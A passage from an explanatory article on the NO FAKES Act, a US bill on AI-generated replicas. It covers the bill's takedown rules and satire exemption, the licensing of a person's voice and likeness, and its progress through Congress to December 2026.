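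The bill's text strongly supports these critics. If a comedian posts a realistic replica of a senator a week before an election and the senator's office sends a notice, the site must decide whether the video is satire. The site owes damages if it keeps the video up and a court later decides it wasn't satire, but owes nothing for removing lawful satire. The bill reduces damages for a site that reasonably believed a video was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably mistook a replica for satire. Once removed, the video would stay down until after the election, even if the comedian went to a notary, gave the senator's office an address and agreed to be sued.

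Bennett replied that the bill lists the protected uses explicitly "to ensure there is no uncertainty." The list should help a defendant in court, but it helps less at the takedown stage, where a company with money at risk applies it without first hearing from the uploader.

The current version does penalize abuse of the notice system. A person who knowingly misrepresents a video in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This should discourage careless mass notices, but it doesn't help the comedian if the senator's staff considered the satire exemption in good faith and read it too narrowly.

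### Licensing one's identity

In February 2024, Rothman, the law professor who had opposed New York's 2018 bill, told a House subcommittee that a law meant to protect people's identities could let others take control of those identities. A new performer desperate for a contract might sign away the use of his or her voice and face, and the law would then protect the company that held the rights.

Bennett answered in the *Daily Journal* that the bill has "guardrails," namely written consent, a specific description and a limited term. The committee strengthened them in June 2026 by requiring a living adult's own signature, whereas the text introduced in May had let an "authorized representative" sign. It also barred involuntary transfers through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order. These changes address much of Rothman's earlier objection that New York's bill made a person's identity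 transferable.

They do not remove unequal bargaining power. A company could still obtain a ten-year exclusive license and, after the license expired, keep using replicas made under it, as long as the company kept to the original terms. Record companies get a further advantage because they can sue over replicas of artists they have under exclusive contract.

### Progress in Congress

A bipartisan group of senators led by Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn released the first draft in October 2023. At a Senate hearing on April 30, 2024, Crabtree-Ireland, not Bennett, testified for SAG-AFTRA. The Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the major studios, did not yet support the bill. Its lawyer, Ben Sheffner, warned at the hearing that a broad law could restrict films about real people, and asked for clear exemptions and for federal law to override state laws. The association backed the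 bill when the senators formally introduced it that July. The bill exempted documentary and biographical works, but it overrode state laws much less than the studios had wanted.

Congress did not pass the 2024 bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025. In February 2026, Bennett listed the Motion Picture Association, the record industry's trade group, broadcasters, IBM, OpenAI and Google among its supporters. He also joined a panel on the bill at the Mondo.NYC conference while he was general counsel. Mondo.NYC's *Jeffrey Bennett* describes the panel's topic as the bill's status and how to build consensus across industries and parties, but does not report his remarks.

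The sponsors introduced a revised version of the NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026, the fourth in about three years according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled a markup, a session to amend and vote on a bill, for June 11. On June 9, Bennett discussed the bill on the union's podcast with the actors Joely Fisher and Jason George. SAG-AFTRA's episode notes (2026) said the bill was the closest it had come to becoming law and promoted a "take down and stay down" process. "Stay down" fairly describes how the bill treats exact copies uploaded after a notice, but overstates how it treats altered ones. The union's open letter had more than 16,000 signatures by June 16, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026).

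The committee approved the bill on June 18, a week later than planned. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, called the result unanimous. As Roll Call reported, the committee held a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, and four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech: Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that senators with First Amendment concerns believed they could resolve them before a full Senate vote.

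They had not done so by September 30, when Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Cruz blocked the request. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relayed a Politico report, he asked whether the bill might cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is." Cruz offered to keep working with Blackburn and objected only "as of now."

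His objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate can still take up the bill through ordinary debate and a vote. Lawmakers were still arguing over its effect on free speech on November 21, when Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, called on Congress to pass it (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law. If the Senate and House do not both pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.
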